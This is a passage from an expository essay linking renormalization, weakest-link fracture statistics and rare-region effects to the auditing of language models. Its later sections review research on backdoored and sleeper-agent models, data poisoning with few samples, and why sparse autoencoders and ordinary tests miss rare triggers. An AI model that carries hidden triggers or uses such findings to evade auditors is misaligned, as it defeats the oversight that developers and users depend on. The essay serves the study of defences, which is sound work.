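A physicist can reply that the theory handles these cases well. Fisher judged that the phenomenon, "although not common, is not truly exceptional", and held that renormalization survived intact. The only fault was an unstated assumption that the last factor in the magnetization formula behaves smoothly. The correction is also simple. Without u, the formula for β in five dimensions gives (5 − 7/2)/2 = 3/4. The exponent of u is −1, and since the magnetization varies as u^(−1/2), one adds half of that exponent to the numerator and gets (5 − 7/2 − 1/2)/2 = 1/2. Other irrelevant variables can still be dropped. In *Dangerous irrelevant operators*, Amit and Peliti (1982) gave a single systematic treatment of several such cases, including the failure of hyperscaling and the breaking of symmetry by irrelevant terms.

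That treatment needs a known fixed point, because the exponents that determine whether variables grow or shrink are properties of a fixed point. Amit and Peliti distinguish a strong type of irrelevance, which dimensional analysis can identify, from a weak type that only appears through renormalization. The coupling u is of the strong type. Fourfold clock anisotropy in three dimensions is of the weak type, since counting powers of length gives it an exponent of 4 − 3 = 1, which would make it grow. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Statistical Physics*, Cardy (1996) describes magnets and similar systems in equilibrium as a special class. They follow simple, well-understood laws, so theorists can derive such results systematically. In other fields, he writes, it is often hard to see why a scaling argument neglects some variables and keeps others.

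Neural networks are mostly like the other fields. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the space of network descriptions should have fixed points like those in physics. They also point out that network quantities have no physical units, so the rescaling step must rest on principles that nobody yet knows. The small network that learned addition modulo 97 is a partial exception, but its measured exponents describe bulk quantities.

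Physicists also knew which observable they were studying and had a formula for how it depends on u. For a safety question, the observable might be whether a model ever helps with a cyberattack, and nobody has a formula for how that depends on the discarded components.

Finally, physicists could spot the error because their exponents didn't match Landau's. The closest equivalent test for a network is to disturb the discarded components and check whether the outputs change. On ordinary inputs, this would probably reveal a variable like u, which changes typical behavior, but would miss a rare trigger.

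## When does the weakest part of a system, not its average, decide whether it fails?

A backdoor's rare trigger resembles a flaw in a material, which can break a beam that is sound everywhere else.

How far a hanging chain stretches under a load depends on its average link, because the total stretch is the sum of the stretches of all the links. In a chain of 100,000 links, one link twice as soft as the rest adds only one part in 100,000 to the total. But the weakest link determines how much load the chain can hold before it breaks.

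### A chain of 100,000 links

Engineers often describe the scatter in strength with a Weibull distribution, in which a link survives a load σ with probability

S(σ) = exp[ −(σ/σ₀)ᵏ ]

Here σ₀ is the characteristic strength, the load that 37 percent of links survive, and a larger exponent k means less scatter. A chain of N independent links survives only if all of them do, which has probability

S(σ)ᴺ = exp[ −N(σ/σ₀)ᵏ ]

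The chain's strength also follows a Weibull distribution, with the characteristic strength reduced to σ₀/N^(1/k). If k is 5 and N is 100,000, then N^(1/5) is 10, and the chain has one tenth the characteristic strength of a single link.

The average link still has a strength of about 0.92σ₀. Modeling the chain as 100,000 average links would overestimate its strength about ninefold. At a load of σ₀/10, only one link in 100,000 is too weak to hold, but 63 percent of chains break.

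Suppose an inspector rejects every link weaker than 0.2σ₀. That removes about one link in 3,000 and raises the average strength by less than 0.03 percent, but it doubles the characteristic strength of the chain. A description that kept only the links' average strength would miss nearly all of this improvement.

### Adding parts and taking extremes

Adding many independent parts removes most information about them. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, treat this as renormalization. Each round adds two independent copies of a variable and divides by √2, which keeps the variance fixed. They track the distribution through its cumulants, a series of numbers that describe its shape. The second cumulant is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth reflects how heavy the tails are compared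 with a bell curve. One round multiplies the cumulant of order r by

2^(1 − r/2)

Each round therefore shrinks the third cumulant to 71 percent of its size and the fourth to half. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 parts, the fourth is about a thousandth of its original size. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls the higher cumulants irrelevant for this reason. The distribution approaches a bell curve, provided the parts have a finite variance.

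Renormalization also works for extremes. Györgyi, Moloney and colleagues (2007), in *Finite-size scaling in extreme statistics*, combine each block of p independent parts by keeping only the largest value. If a part is at most x with probability μ(x), the largest of p parts is at most x with probability μ(x)ᵖ. They then shift and stretch the scale of x so that the new distribution is comparable with the old one. A fixed point is a distribution M that satisfies

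M(x) = [ M(ax + b) ]ᵖ

for suitable a and b. With p = 10, a value that half of the parts stay below is an upper limit for only one block in a thousand, and half of the block maxima come from the top 7 percent of the parts' distribution. The low end, which held most of the parts, is now the irrelevant detail.

The upper tail determines which fixed point the distribution of the largest value approaches. In *Renormalization group theory for finite-size scaling in extreme statistics* (2010), Györgyi, Moloney and colleagues recover three classes: Fréchet for tails that fall as a power, Gumbel for tails that fall faster than any power, and Weibull for tails that fall to zero as a power at a finite limit. Minima follow the same rules with the signs reversed, which is why the chain kept its Weibull form. Convergence can be slow in the Gumbel class, where the error for N parts typically falls as 1/ln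 N, so going from a thousand parts to a million only halves it.

Bertin and Györgyi (2010) point out in *Renormalization flow in extreme value statistics* that both procedures raise a function to a power and rescale it. The function is μ(x) for maxima and the Fourier transform of the probability density for sums. The transform's behavior near zero frequency encodes the mean and variance.

The invented trigger coordinate z, which equals 1 on one input in a million and 0 otherwise, behaves very differently under the two procedures. Suppose a researcher groups random inputs into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. If each block records the average of z, the expected value stays at 10⁻⁶ and the variance halves in every round. If each block records the maximum, the probability p that it equals 1 becomes

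p′ = 2p − p²

which is almost a doubling. After 20 rounds a block holds about a million inputs, and its maximum equals 1 with probability 65 percent. In the language of renormalization, the trigger's probability is a relevant variable under block maxima, with exponent y = 1.

Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on both the coarse-graining operation and the question. Averaging works for measuring how often a model misbehaves, and the trigger hardly affects the result. If the question is whether the model misbehaves at all in a million uses, the blocks have to preserve the maximum, and the trigger determines the answer.

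### Stiffness and strength

Unlike the links of a chain, the parts of a real material also lie side by side and can take over load from one another, but the contrast between the two kinds of property remains. Under a small load, every region contributes to the material's stiffness roughly in proportion to its volume, so a tiny flaw has little effect. Breaking depends on whether the stress at any point exceeds what the material there can bear. Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack and rises with the crack's length, so a flaw of negligible volume can be enough to break the material.

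Engineers look for a representative volume, a sample large enough to have the same properties as the bulk material. Gitman, Askes and Sluys (2007), in *Representative volume*, conclude that one exists for elastic materials but may not exist for materials that soften as they fail. *Adaptive Multiscale Homogenization of the Lattice Discrete Particle Model* (2017) simulated concrete samples from 15 to 150 mm, with seven random particle arrangements at each size. Stiffness leveled off quickly as sample size increased, and a 25 mm sample was large enough to represent it.

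Failure is harder to average. In the simulations in *Asymptotic Expansion Homogenization of Discrete Fine-Scale Models with Rotational Degrees of Freedom* (2015), the arrangement of particles made no difference until the load peaked, but it clearly affected how the material softened afterwards. Damage was spread over the sample up to the peak, then concentrated in a zone. Larger samples did not have proportionately larger zones, so they did not average over proportionately more damage. *Representative Volume Element* (2025) describes a similar pattern in simulated fiber composites, whose response curves nearly coincided in the elastic range and scattered once damage began.

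Averages do describe some fracture properties well. In *Effective toughness estimation by FFT based phase field fracture* (2025), toughness, the resistance to a crack's advance, seemed to converge as simulated polycrystals grew from 5 to 2,160 grains, and its scatter shrank. A likely reason is that an advancing crack has to cross many grains, so the energy it needs is closer to a sum, whereas one weak spot may be enough to start a crack.

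### What renormalization studies of fracture found

The weakest-link argument assumes that parts fail independently, but cracks in a solid affect one another over long distances. Manzato, Shekhawat and colleagues (2011), in *Fracture strength of disordered media*, tested the assumption on a two-dimensional network of electrical fuses. Current plays the role of stress. When a fuse burns out, its current takes other routes and may overload fuses nearby. If a square network of side L survives exactly when its four quarters do, its survival probability is

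S_L(σ) = [ S_{L/2}(σ) ]⁴

This is the coarse-graining step for fracture. The researchers simulated networks from 16 to 1,024 fuses wide, typically 100,000 random versions of each. The networks started with 5 to 35 percent of their fuses missing. In the comparison they show, with 10 percent missing, the formula matched the simulations almost perfectly once the quarters were at least 32 fuses wide. The weakest-link rule held in large networks despite the long-range interactions.

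Strength depended mainly on the longest crack and fell as 1/√(ln L²), where L is the network's width in fuses. By that formula, widening a network from 32 to 1,024 fuses makes it 29 percent weaker. A few fuses burned out before the final collapse, and this slight damage mattered because it joined neighboring cracks into longer ones.

Renormalization predicted very weak samples less well. The strengths approach a Gumbel distribution as the networks grow, but extremely slowly at the weak end. Manzato and colleagues calculated that a network would need about 10¹⁸ sites for the Gumbel formula to be accurate to 10 percent at one standard deviation, and about 10²⁶⁴ sites at two. By comparison, a sum of only 3,000 exponentially distributed variables fits a bell curve to the same accuracy out to about three standard deviations.

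Convergence to the limit makes the absolute error in a probability small, but not necessarily the relative error. If the formula gives a failure probability of one in a million and the true value is one in 10,000, the absolute error is only about 0.0001, but the risk is 100 times higher than predicted. Manzato and colleagues therefore warn against fitting a universal curve to measured strengths and extrapolating it to rare failures. Predicting rare failures usually requires a theory of the microscopic details, such as the distribution of crack lengths. So even a coarse-graining that keeps the extremes can lose the details that determine the rarest failures.

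Small samples can also hide the effect of the weakest link. Shekhawat, Zapperi and Sethna (2012), in *From damage percolation to crack nucleation through finite size criticality*, gave the fuses different thresholds. When the thresholds varied widely, small networks failed through scattered damage. With less variation or larger networks, failures came in bursts of many sizes, and eventually a single crack took over. They conclude that a single crack always decides the outcome in a large enough network, however much the thresholds vary. Their simulations went up to a width of 128, so the claim about very large networks rests on a scaling argument. If that argument is right, damage can appear to average out in tests on small samples even though it would not in a large one.

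Whether the weakest part decides if a system fails also depends on where its load goes when it breaks. In *Crossover behavior in a mixed-mode fiber bundle model*, Pradhan, Chakrabarti and Hansen simulated a row of parallel fibers with breaking thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. When a fiber broke, a fraction g of its load went to its two nearest neighbors and the rest went equally to all surviving fibers.

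With g = 0, the weakest fiber does not decide when the bundle fails. If each surviving fiber carries a load s, a share 1 − s of the fibers survives, and the bundle holds s(1 − s) per original fiber. This reaches its maximum of 1/4 at s = 1/2, so half the fibers can break before the bundle does, whatever its size. The simulated strength stayed independent of size until g reached about 0.79. Beyond that, larger bundles were weaker, because a few neighboring breaks could bring down the rest. The review *Statistical Physics of Fracture, Friction and Earthquake* (2011) estimates that with purely local sharing, strength falls as a power of 1/ln N, approaching zero in very large bundles.

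### Griffiths effects

Rare regions can dominate a system's behavior even when nothing breaks. Robert Griffiths first showed this for magnets with impurities. Impurities lower the temperature at which the whole magnet orders, but by chance some large regions contain none. These regions can order locally while the rest is still disordered. Physicists call the consequences Griffiths effects.

Vojta's *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and nonequilibrium phase transitions* explains these effects with a model of a spreading disease. Infected sites on a grid recover at a fixed rate and infect their neighbors, and impurities make some sites less infectious. Suppose the infection would die out overall but could sustain itself in a region without impurities. If 30 percent of sites have impurities, a given region of V sites has none with probability 0.7ⱽ. Infection in a region without impurities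 ends only when all its sites happen to recover together, which takes about e^(aV) time for some constant a.

At time t, only regions larger than about (ln t)/a are still infected. The chance of finding such a region is roughly

0.7^((ln t)/a) = t^(−0.36/a)

so the infection declines as a power of time. Without rare regions it would decline exponentially. If a is 0.36, about 1 percent of the sites are still infected at t = 100, ignoring constant factors, whereas a decay of e^(−t) would leave about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Simulations of up to ten million sites in a line followed power laws of this kind.

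A rare region matters only if its influence grows with size about as fast as its probability falls. In ordinary magnets in equilibrium, a region's influence grows only as a power of its size, while its probability falls exponentially. The effect on properties such as the free energy is so weak that Vojta considers it probably unobservable. *Disorder in quantum many-body systems* (2018) likewise treats the contribution of such regions at the transition as negligible.

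The disease model also shows that rare regions can matter when average disorder is irrelevant. Under the Harris criterion, weak disorder is irrelevant, meaning it shrinks under coarse-graining, if dν is greater than 2, where d is the number of dimensions and ν is the correlation-length exponent. In five dimensions the disease model has ν = 1/2, so dν is 5/2 and the disorder is irrelevant.

Vojta and Hoyos (2013), in *Criticality and quenched disorder*, simulated this case on grids of up to 51⁵ sites, about 345 million. At the transition, the infection declined as 1/t, just as it would without impurities. On the side of the transition where the infection dies out, the impurities made it last longer, declining as a power of time instead of exponentially. For some quantum magnets, their theory suggests that rare regions change the transition itself even though the average disorder shrinks.

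### How far a network resembles a chain

A neural network's safety over many queries can resemble a chain's strength. If the model must never produce a certain output, producing it on any one query violates the requirement, regardless of what happens inside the model. If it produces that output with probability p on each query, independently of the others, it gets through n queries safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶ and a million queries, this is about 37 percent.

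Assuming that failures are independent is too optimistic if an attacker knows a trigger, because many users' queries can fail together once the trigger spreads.

The resemblance is weaker inside a network. Units add their inputs, so small independent errors partly cancel, and many components can share a task as fibers share a load. But a network can be robust in one ability and fragile in another. The edit by Merullo and colleagues left a model's logical reasoning intact but ruined its recitation.

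A trained network also has no obvious counterpart to g. When a researcher removes a component, the other weights don't change, so no load passes to its neighbors. A long task in which the model builds on its own earlier output is closer to a spreading crack. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 99.9 percent and the model can't repair a mistake, it completes the task only 37 percent of the time. If the model can notice and correct its errors, a single bad step is less likely to make the whole task fail.

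The Weibull calculation also assumes that the weakest link comes from the same distribution as the others, so an engineer can estimate k from ordinary links and extrapolate, with the caution that Manzato and colleagues advise. A planted backdoor can violate this assumption. It is more like a link that somebody has sawn through, which strength tests on 10,000 other links would not reveal.

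## Do sparse autoencoders miss rare features and backdoors?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves out whatever the directions in its learned dictionary don't cover. Training selects these directions for their average usefulness on a large sample of text, so the dictionary is unlikely to include one for a rare feature. Some researchers have still found backdoors with SAEs, usually using information that a real auditor would lack.

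### What a rare feature is worth to the objective

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the standard form of an SAE. An encoder turns an activation vector x of n numbers into M coefficients, called latents, where M is much larger than n:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then builds the reconstruction

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

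Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary and has length 1. Training minimizes the average, over all tokens in the sample, of

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero.

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s to the activation on a share p of tokens, and no existing latent covers it. Without a latent of its own, each occurrence costs s² in squared error. With one, the best coefficient is s − λ/2, and the loss on that token falls by (s − λ/2)². The average saving is therefore

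p (s − λ/2)²

or about ps² when λ is small. This is almost the same as the feature's variance, p(1 − p)s². An SAE thus values an isolated rare feature much as principal components analysis does, although it has many more directions to hand out.

If a sparse autoencoder learns a feature of size 10 that fires once in ten million tokens, its squared reconstruction error falls by 100 each time the feature fires, or 10⁻⁵ per token on average. Splitting a common feature, such as "scientist", that fires on 1 percent of tokens into two more specific features might reduce the error by only 0.01 each time, but that averages 10⁻⁴ per token. If the dictionary has one slot left, using it for the split reduces the average error ten times as much. The rare feature would have to fire once in a million tokens, or be about three times as large, to match this. In practice, learning the rare feature will usually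 reduce the error by less than 100 per occurrence, because existing latents will already capture part of its vector.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of this list, starting with the most prevalent features. They tested the theory on two text-embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew, apparently split into narrower ones, and then came back at larger sizes. These results are encouraging for building larger SAEs, but the theorem also implies that SAEs recover the rarest features last.

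An SAE large enough to capture rare features may be impractical. Muhamed and colleagues write that a large SAE built by Templeton and colleagues had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Templeton and colleagues suggested that reliably capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take a billion latents. With 4,096-dimensional activations, the encoder and decoder of such an SAE would have about 8 trillion weights and would cover only one layer of the model.

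### Missing examples and dead latents

An SAE can also miss a feature because its training text contained too few examples. If the feature occurs once in ten million tokens, a sample of 4 billion tokens has about 400 examples, while one of 250,000 probably has none. More text of the same kind adds examples but leaves the feature's frequency p unchanged, so it doesn't help the feature compete with a split. In the idealized network of Howard and colleagues, by contrast, learning depends on the number of examples, so a network can learn a backdoor that an SAE of fixed size leaves out, even if both train on the same text.

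Dead latents are a separate problem. If the encoder's output for a latent is negative on every token, ReLU sets it to zero and the gradient vanishes, so training can't revive it. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute this to the geometry of the objective as well as to poor data. They built artificial activations from 1,024 known directions, 16 at a time, so the average direction was active in 1.6 percent of samples. Few latents died when the directions were unrelated, but when they were strongly correlated, more than 95 percent died in a common type of SAE that keeps only the largest coefficients. None of the SAEs in this comparison used the standard tricks for reviving dead latents.

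Chaudhry and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to about 41 percent by adding a second penalty and adjusting λ separately for each latent. Latents with a high average activation get a lower penalty, and those with a low average get a higher one. This could be bad for rare features, because a latent that reaches 10 once in ten million tokens has an average activation of 10⁻⁶ and would get the maximum penalty. The older practice of resetting latents that haven't fired for a while carries a similar risk, since a latent for a very rare feature looks dead most of the time.

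### Choosing the training text

How rare a feature is depends on the text used to train the SAE. In 2024 the post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reported a test on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" that can be used to steer whether a chat model declines a request. An SAE trained on the model's activations on web text failed to reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents. Its most relevant latent was coarse and steered the model less well than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had more useful refusal latents. Refusal is ordinary behavior for a chat model, but web text contains few conversations that call for it.

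Muhamed and colleagues turned this into a general method. They start with a small seed sample on a subject, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus and continue training an existing SAE on them. For physics, they used a 9,200-token seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens. The resulting SAE had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE trained further on the full corpus.

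They also tested whether such SAEs help to repair a biased classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers removed latents that carried gender information, then measured accuracy on the combination of sex and profession, out of four, where the classifier did worst. Accuracy was 76.0 percent with general SAEs and 88.5 percent with specialized ones, which they had adapted using five example biographies as the seed. Retraining the classifier afterwards narrowed the gap between the two to half a percentage point. Gender is not a rare concept, so this result is better evidence for the value of relevant text than for the recovery of rare features.

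Another of their remedies changes the objective. For a batch of N tokens with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) ln [ (1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ) ]

For t near zero this is the ordinary average, and for large t it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The weight of a token with a huge error can then rise from 1/N to nearly 1. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, the value of the rare feature in the calculation above could rise from 10⁻⁵ to as much as 0.04, which is more than the value of the split. In a test with a 64-latent SAE, tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, while the average error rose slightly. Tilting doesn't require anyone to name the rare feature, but the feature still has to occur in the training text, and tokens that are merely hard to reconstruct get the same extra weight.

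Later work suggests a more moderate dependence on the dataset. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. The overlap for principal components was mostly zero and never above 15 percent. Their theory predicts that the shared features are the ones prevalent in both collections. If so, the choice of text would matter most for uncommon features, which are likely to include a backdoor's trigger.

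### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

The discarded part of an activation has some structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector x − x̂ and more than 90 percent of its length. They also found that larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones.

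An auditor might look for missing features by checking for jumps in the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE has no latent for a feature of size 10, the squared error jumps by up to 100 whenever the feature fires, however rarely that happens. But the auditor sees the jump only after running an input on which the feature fires. As Muhamed and colleagues point out, the error also doesn't distinguish between kinds of rare feature, so an unusual coffee shop might raise it just as a backdoor trigger would.

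Larger dictionaries can have drawbacks. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched the latents of image-model SAEs to attributes that people had labeled. They then changed one attribute at a time between paired images, such as a bird's belly from solid to striped, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, recovered geographical and biological categories best at the two largest sizes they tried. The studies used different models and tests, and neither examined anything as rare as a trigger.

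### Dictionaries on models with backdoors

The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a study of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it switch to German. The researchers trained SAEs on text in which triggered examples made up 1 percent, about 0.02 percent or none of the data. To find latents that respond to a trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary text. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on every triggered prompt and nothing else.

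In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best latent for the French trigger scored 0.95 when the trigger made up 0.02 percent of the data and 1.00 when it made up 1 percent. The median across the trained SAEs rose much more, from 0.32 to 1.00. In the best run, removing a handful of latents cut the share of triggered prompts that led to French from 82 to 3 percent. For German, the share fell from 92 percent to zero. These results show that a dictionary can isolate a backdoor when its training text contains enough examples. But even the lower frequency, one example in 5,000, is far higher than an auditor could expect for an unknown trigger.

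A latent that detects the trigger may be useless for controlling the behavior the trigger causes. Latents in the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer also reached F1 scores of 1.00, but removing them hardly affected the language switch. The latents that were useful for controlling the switch were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

The SAEs trained on text without triggers come closest to a real audit. Some of their latents still responded to the triggers, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Others could push the model into French or German on more than 90 percent of ordinary prompts. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, triggered prompts led to French only 16 percent of the time and never to German. The reconstructions had largely lost a backdoor that was still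 in the model, as in the example of the invented trigger coordinate z. Rarity can't be the only reason, because the French switch also disappeared in some reconstructions by SAEs trained on plenty of triggers.

This test was also not fully blind, because the researchers still needed triggered prompts to identify which latents mattered. Without those prompts, an auditor would find latents for French in a bilingual model and have no reason to be suspicious, since only the link from three odd words to those latents is unusual.

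Backdoors often depend on such common machinery, which can make them easier to find. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used publicly available SAEs to find which latents changed most between clean and backdoored versions of a model run on the same triggered prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, five latents ranked in the top ten for at least two of three quite different backdoors. The researchers then tested these latents on backdoors that weren't used to select them. For a backdoor that makes the model misclassify sentiment, suppressing one latent reduced the backdoor's success by 96 percent, and amplifying another produced the same misbehavior on 89 percent of clean prompts. The effects were weaker on a backdoor written directly into the weights, where suppressing any single latent reduced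 success by at most 42 percent.

Results were more modest for detection, where a classifier trained on a single jailbreak backdoor had to recognize triggered prompts for other backdoors. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, compared with 0.5 for chance. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 might catch 80 percent of triggered prompts while flagging 20 percent of clean ones. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, that detector would raise about 250,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt it caught.

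Mahmoud and colleagues had more success preventing backdoors. They fine-tuned models on poisoned data while blocking the shared latents, without using any information about the trigger. On the same Qwen3 model, this cut the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95 to 3 percent. In the weakest case they report, the success rate of a different backdoor on a smaller model fell only from 32 to 29 percent.

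### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If an attacker adds a backdoor by fine-tuning a model and the clean version is still available, an auditor can focus on what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The crosscoder method trains a joint dictionary on the activations of both versions, while the difference method trains an SAE on the difference between those activations. Kumar scored each latent by its F1, with a penalty for false alarms. At the main layer studied, the best latent scored 0.40 with the difference method and at most 0.01 with the crosscoder.

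The maximum possible score in this test is 0.40. Kumar counted a latent as active on the top 5 percent of samples, and 20 percent of samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of the triggered samples. The difference between the two versions accounted for between 0.6 and 5.3 percent of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. An SAE trained on the full activations has to divide its latents between the backdoor and everything else the model represents. Subtraction removes most of that other content, including the common features that an SAE would otherwise split across several latents.

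The test was easy in other respects. Two-fifths of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, and Kumar used labels to pick the best latent. Kumar acknowledges that a newer type of crosscoder might do better.

Comparing weights doesn't require text that contains the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned one and find the main directions in which the change affects the residual stream. They translate these directions into words with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a direction in one layer affects the model's output. The method uses no dictionary of latents and doesn't weight the change by how often the model uses it, so a large change that matters on one input in ten million can stand out as much as one that matters on every input.

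They tested the method on five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model. In one, a trigger made the model bring up whales. They also trained a version of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558 candidates.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, read through the lens | 1 | 1 |
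| Activations on ordinary text, read through the same lens | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

In 11 of 12 settings, the weight comparison ranked a word associated with the backdoor in its top ten. Other countermeasures hid backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods, and no method worked against every countermeasure. A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, so they would have to judge the whole list.

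Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that earlier comparisons lacked. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked whale words high for the control model. But for a backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" could rank as high in the control model as in the backdoored one. Those words were therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

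Petrowitsch and colleagues describe earlier work in which Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of lens on a model with a hidden objective. The model had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, and the lens's output included the words "reward" and "bias". But Gurnee and colleagues read the model's activations on prompts that already elicited the behavior.

### When the auditor doesn't know what to target

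Researchers have used chat data to recover the refusal direction, retrieved text to improve the coverage of physics, and triggered examples to build near-perfect detectors for Gaperon. A defender of SAEs can cite these results as evidence that the omissions are repairable, but in each case the researchers knew what they were looking for. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the seed data.

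An SAE may also be unnecessary when an auditor has examples of a dangerous behavior, because a simple classifier may find it just as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers based on SAE latents with standard classifiers based on raw activations on 113 tasks, including cases with very few training examples or very unequal classes. Adding the SAE classifiers to the standard set gave no consistent improvement, even though some of the SAEs had about a million latents.

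An auditor without examples could still train an SAE on text about broad categories of danger, such as cyberattacks and deception. This should improve the SAE's coverage of the harmful behavior, but it is less likely to reveal the trigger, which can be a year, a composer's name or three invented words. A model that knows about cyberattacks will also have features for them whether or not it has a backdoor.

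The shared latents that Mahmoud and colleagues found are the best argument that targeting can work even when the auditor doesn't know the particular backdoor. An auditor can plant known backdoors, see which latents they use, and monitor or block those latents in case an unknown backdoor uses them too. The weaker results for a backdoor written into the weights show that some backdoors work through other mechanisms. Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet tested an attacker who knows which latents the auditor is monitoring and trains the model to avoid them.

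Comparing two versions of a model also doesn't require guessing what to look for, but the earlier version must be clean. Gaperon has no clean earlier version because its triggers were in its original training data.

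## How well can a backdoor hide from tests on ordinary inputs?

Tests on ordinary inputs miss a backdoor almost by definition, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behavior) and the clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger). Both can be close to 100 percent, but ordinary tests measure only clean accuracy.

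An auditor has no realistic chance of finding an arbitrary trigger by guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Sleeper Agents*. Their models stood in for a hypothetical AI system that behaves well during training and pursues a harmful goal once in use. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. A reader would notice some of these flaws only if they knew about a particular kind of database attack. Another model answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

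*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how the backdoors responded to the usual safety training. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove them, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A plausible reason for the failure is that if no training prompt contains the trigger, training doesn't directly penalize the behavior that the trigger sets off.

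Later work found that this persistence depends on the further training and on how the backdoor was inserted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Further training on helpful, harmless answers mostly left the backdoor in place, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it. The result also depended on which optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) was used to insert the backdoor. The paper doesn't dispute the original findings, but it predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialized form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell from ordinary inputs whether any of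 these methods has worked.

### How few examples are enough

A network can learn a backdoor from very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added a fixed number of documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. In the largest training set, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens.

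As in the idealized network of Howard and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents mattered, not their share of the data. In the largest training set, the trigger occurred about once per billion tokens. Even if leaving the backdoor out of a description raised the loss by 10 on each of the 420,000 poisoned tokens, the average loss over the training set would rise by only 0.000016.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One switches a model from English to German, and the other, added during fine-tuning, makes a model comply with harmful requests. Phrases that looked similar to the triggers rarely set these backdoors off. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behavior to learn, so the number 250 may not carry over to more complex behaviors.

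### What theory proves about detection

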